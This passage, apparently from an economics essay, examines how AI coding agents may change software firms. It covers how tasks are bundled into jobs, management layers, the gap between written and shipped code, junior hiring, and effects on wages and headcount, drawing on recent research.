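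*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds that automating workers' tasks may first reduce the number of people each manager supervises and then increase it. Under some conditions, workers end up able to solve every problem and the firm has only one layer. So a company whose managers become busier in the first year of using agents can't conclude that this will last.

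### Splitting jobs and widening them

Becker and Murphy's theory is about how far to divide work, but not which tasks belong in the same job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models that choice. In the model, a job's pay depends on its most expert task, so it is expensive to have an expert do simpler tasks as well. But if someone else does the simpler tasks, that person has to work out what the expert already knows.

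Suppose a senior developer costs £80 an hour and a junior £40. The senior has just designed the online shop's cancellation feature. Writing tests for it takes three hours, but the junior would first need four hours to understand the feature.

| | Senior writes the tests | Junior writes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | £240 | £280 |
| AI explains the feature, so the junior needs one hour to catch up | £240 | £160 |
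| AI cuts the work to one hour, but whoever directs it must understand the feature | £80 | £200 |
| AI cuts the work to one hour, and anyone can direct it | £80 | £40 |

Without AI, the senior developer keeps the task of writing the tests. If AI explains the feature, the company should give that task to the junior developer, even though AI hasn't automated any of it. If AI writes the tests but needs direction from someone who understands the feature, the task stays in the senior's job, and the company has less reason to move work to a junior. If anyone can direct the AI, the company should split the tasks between two people.

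Today's agents probably fit the third row best for complicated work, because people who know the problem get better results from them. In Gans's theory, automation can also preserve the most expert job and eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task, which would hurt junior developers.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies the theory to a radiologist whose hospital starts using AI to read scans. The hospital could have the radiologist handle both consultations and monitoring the AI, or give the monitoring to a specialist. A software company has a similar choice about whether the developer who directs an agent should also talk to customers.

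*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, also focuses on the drawbacks of breaking up a job. A talk summary on Princeton's website lists reasons tasks may belong in one job: people may need to synchronise them, one task may provide knowledge that is useful for another, or an employer may only be able to measure their results together. All of these could apply to specifying and approving the cancellation feature. If the feature fails, for example, it may be unclear whether the specification or the check was at fault.

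Agents may also take over tasks that people do better. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, some of which AI carries out in unbroken chains. A developer might write better documentation than an agent, but if documentation comes between coding and testing, the disruption of interrupting the agent may outweigh the improvement. If so, heavy use of AI for a task doesn't prove that AI does it better than people.

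### Will AI flatten software companies?

Hoffmann and colleagues say their results point to AI's potential to flatten organisational hierarchies. This is an inference, because they didn't observe any company's hierarchy. It holds only if AI reduces the coordination each employee requires, managers use the saved time to supervise more people, faster production doesn't create a need for more coordination, and companies respond by removing layers of management.

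AI seems to reduce some coordination work. The open-source developers did relatively less project management, and office workers in the Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment spent less time on email. But the office workers spent just as long in meetings, which probably take up more of a manager's coordination time than writing status reports.

Managers with spare time may not use it to supervise more people. Some have used AI to write more code themselves. The number of people they can supervise is also limited. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) divides the time a manager spends on each employee into a routine part, which AI can reduce, and a part that needs human judgement. Suppose each employee takes 5% of a manager's time, with 3% for routine work and 2% for judgement. The manager can supervise at most 20 people now, and even if AI eliminated all the routine work, the limit would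 be 50.

The weakest premise is that faster production requires no extra coordination. At the company that set out to double its output, pull requests grew about twice as fast as the number of people reviewing them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes research in which open-source projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but also needed more coordination. It also cites a finding that an initial gain in development speed came with a lasting increase in code complexity. The people who understand the code would then have to answer more questions about it.

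This finding and that of Hoffmann and colleagues can both be true despite the apparent conflict, because a developer with Copilot may ask coworkers fewer questions while producing more code for them to review. The drop in questions is easier to see in one developer's records, while the increase in code to review is easier to see in the records of a whole project.

Even if managers supervise more people, companies won't necessarily have fewer layers. Imagine a company with 1,000 developers:

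| People per manager | Managers at each level | Total managers | Layers of management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100, 10, 1 | 111 | 3 |
| 20 | 50, 3, 1 | 54 | 3 |
| 32 | 32, 1 | 33 | 2 |

Doubling the number of people per manager halves the number of managers but leaves three layers. A company could cut many management jobs without reducing its number of layers, so studies that count only layers may miss much of the change.

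Some evidence suggests that management layers do disappear. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* reports that Ewens and Giroud (2025) studied more than 3,100 US public companies and found fewer layers of management after they adopted AI, and that Babina and colleagues (2023) found a shift towards flatter structures at firms that invested in AI. Both studies cover firms in general rather than software teams, and the 2023 study can hardly be about coding agents. Companies that adopt AI may also be reorganising for other reasons, such as pressure to cut costs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* warns against concluding from the research on hierarchies that AI must reduce management layers in every firm.

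AI will probably let some managers supervise larger teams where the work is routine and easy to check. It is less likely to do so where agents have multiplied the amount of code and only a few people can judge it.

### Faster coding and the rest of the week

The gain from faster coding depends on how much of their time developers spend writing code. The SAP developers mentioned earlier estimated that they spent 29% of their week on it, or 11.6 hours out of 40. If AI halves that time, the same work takes 34.2 hours, so output can rise by at most about 17% (40 ÷ 34.2 ≈ 1.17). This assumes that each extra feature needs as much planning, review and testing as before. If checking the AI's code adds two hours, the gain falls to about 10%.

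Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by only 41%. A given speedup raises output more when it covers more of the job. Debugging and running tests took another 24% of the SAP developers' time. If AI halved the time for all three activities, output could rise by 36%, almost as much as if it eliminated coding time entirely.

In the same calculation, once AI has halved coding time, halving it again would raise output by about 9%, and so would cutting the time for everything else by a tenth. At that point, a manager may help more by settling the shop's refund rules a day earlier than by writing another pull request.

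Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the best measurements of this difference between code and finished software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their activity changed. A comparison with current non-users would have been less reliable because some of them probably used AI that the researchers couldn't see.

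Adopting code completion raised the number of commits by about 40%. With agents that work alongside the developer, the cumulative increase was about 140%, and with agents that work alone it was 180%. The effect was much smaller further along the process:

| Measure | Level with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
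| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang think people slow down the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. An elasticity of 1 or more would mean that enough extra code could make up for a lack of human effort, while 0 would mean that extra code couldn't make up for any of it.

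Suppose that 1% more code would normally raise the next stage's output by 0.5%, and that human effort at that stage stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code in the model raises the next stage's output by about 21%, tripling it by 24%, and unlimited code by only 26%. With an elasticity of 1, tripling the code would raise output by 73%.

These figures depend on people continuing to do the same work. But a developer who writes less code can spend more time reviewing it, and better agents can take over some of the review. The estimate describes how teams worked up to early 2026 rather than a permanent limit.

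A release is also an imperfect measure of output. A team that releases its software on the first of every month will make the same number of releases with AI, even if each contains twice as many improvements. Commits grew more than twice as much as releases, so the typical release probably contained more. The true increase in useful software could therefore be above 30%, or below it if much of the added code had little value.

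Evidence from app stores makes the second possibility more plausible. In three of the four marketplaces studied, the number of new apps clearly increased from mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. These data include little business software, which most developers in large companies work on.

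The developers also chose when to adopt AI, perhaps because a busy period was coming. To check for this kind of bias, Demirer, Musolff and Yang tried the same method on coding tools without AI. Their estimate for code completion is also fairly close to the 26% increase in productivity from earlier field experiments. The estimates for agents have no similar experimental check, so the agents' effects are less certain.

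For companies, the pattern favours moving people to whichever stage is slowest, which may not mean hiring more managers. *The Customer Is the Builder* mentions a physicist who supervised a coding agent and noticed that a calculation was physically invalid, even though it had passed its numerical tests. A project manager who didn't know the physics could have scheduled that check but not carried it out.

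### Junior developers and managers in the job market

If companies need less code-writing and more judgement, junior developers look most exposed. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) cites research on hiring in 2025 by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, which found that entry-level hiring had declined where AI tends to automate work, while senior jobs were unaffected. The research covers many occupations, not just software, and the fall in hiring could have several causes.

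The obvious explanation for companies hiring fewer beginners is that AI now does the work they used to be given. Ye suggests another. When anyone can produce competent-looking code with AI, employers find it harder to tell which applicants are good, so they prefer people with a track record. Data on former interns could help distinguish the two explanations. Employers have already seen these interns' work, so they should still be hiring them if the problem is judging applicants, but hiring fewer of them if AI has replaced the work.

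Ye's data support the idea that developers care about how their work looks to employers. She studied developers on open-source projects owned by US public companies after Copilot's launch, comparing those more exposed to AI, whose programming languages suited it best, with the rest. Among the more exposed developers, seniors' coding activity rose about 9.2% more than juniors'. Juniors instead produced more original projects, which may be better evidence of ability. Exposed juniors were also more likely to change employers, and the more innovative ones tended to move up.

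Hoffmann and colleagues found the reverse. Free Copilot raised the coding share by 11.2 points among developers who had been on GitHub for a shorter time, but by only 2.5 points among the others. The two studies use very different samples. According to Ye, developers in the Hoffmann study had been on GitHub for about two years on average and four at most, while those in her own study averaged more than seven. Many of the "experienced" developers in Hoffmann's study would therefore count as juniors in Ye's. Neither study shows whether a company should employ more juniors or fewer.

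Frank Nagle, one of Hoffmann's co-authors, told Eastwood that companies that stop hiring beginners are thinking in the short term. If AI helps juniors learn faster, they can take on responsibility sooner. And if few people get experience now, there may not be enough people able to check agents' work in ten years. But training benefits later employers as well as the one that pays for it, so a company may cut junior jobs even if the industry as a whole loses.

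The evidence on managers' jobs is thinner. Firms that adopted AI have flatter structures, which suggests that some management jobs have gone but doesn't show whether those managers left, became individual contributors or simply stopped supervising people. Babina and colleagues found a smaller share of mid- and senior-level employees at firms investing in AI, whereas the newer research finds less hiring at entry level. Generative AI may affect junior people more than older forms of AI did, or the two results may reflect different companies and periods. Payroll records that track developers and managers separately within the same software companies would help.

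### Hours, output, pay and jobs

The shares of developers and managers who use AI for each task are a poor guide to the size of these effects. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that US developers published on GitHub. Yet *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that AI adoption was associated with only a 3.6% increase in code contributions. Most of the AI-written functions probably replaced ones that developers would have written themselves.

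Usage can also hide differences between people with the same job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most of the occupations and tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of workers use it. It also found that methods based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic categories. This could make developers and managers look more alike than they are, for example if requests for a test plan and a staffing plan both count as "planning".

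Usage shares also do not measure working time. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to save time on documentation and debugging, then spends that time improving a tool they enjoy working on. The engineer's job has changed, but the hours and pay recorded on the payroll may be the same.

How automation affects pay depends on which tasks it leaves to people. Gans summarises an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that automating simple tasks raises the expertise a job requires, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise, while automating expert tasks opens the job to more people and can lower wages. The remaining developers may earn more if agents take over routine code and leave them design and approval, but less if agents also take over design and leave people only to confirm that a button works. In both cases, developers would say in a survey that they use AI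 for coding.

The number of jobs also depends on how much more software people want. If each developer produces 30% more and customers want 10% more, companies need about 15% fewer developers (1.10 ÷ 1.30 = 0.85). If customers want 50% more, companies need about 15% more developers. The same calculation applies to managers, but their productivity is much harder to measure because a good decision about what not to build produces no code.
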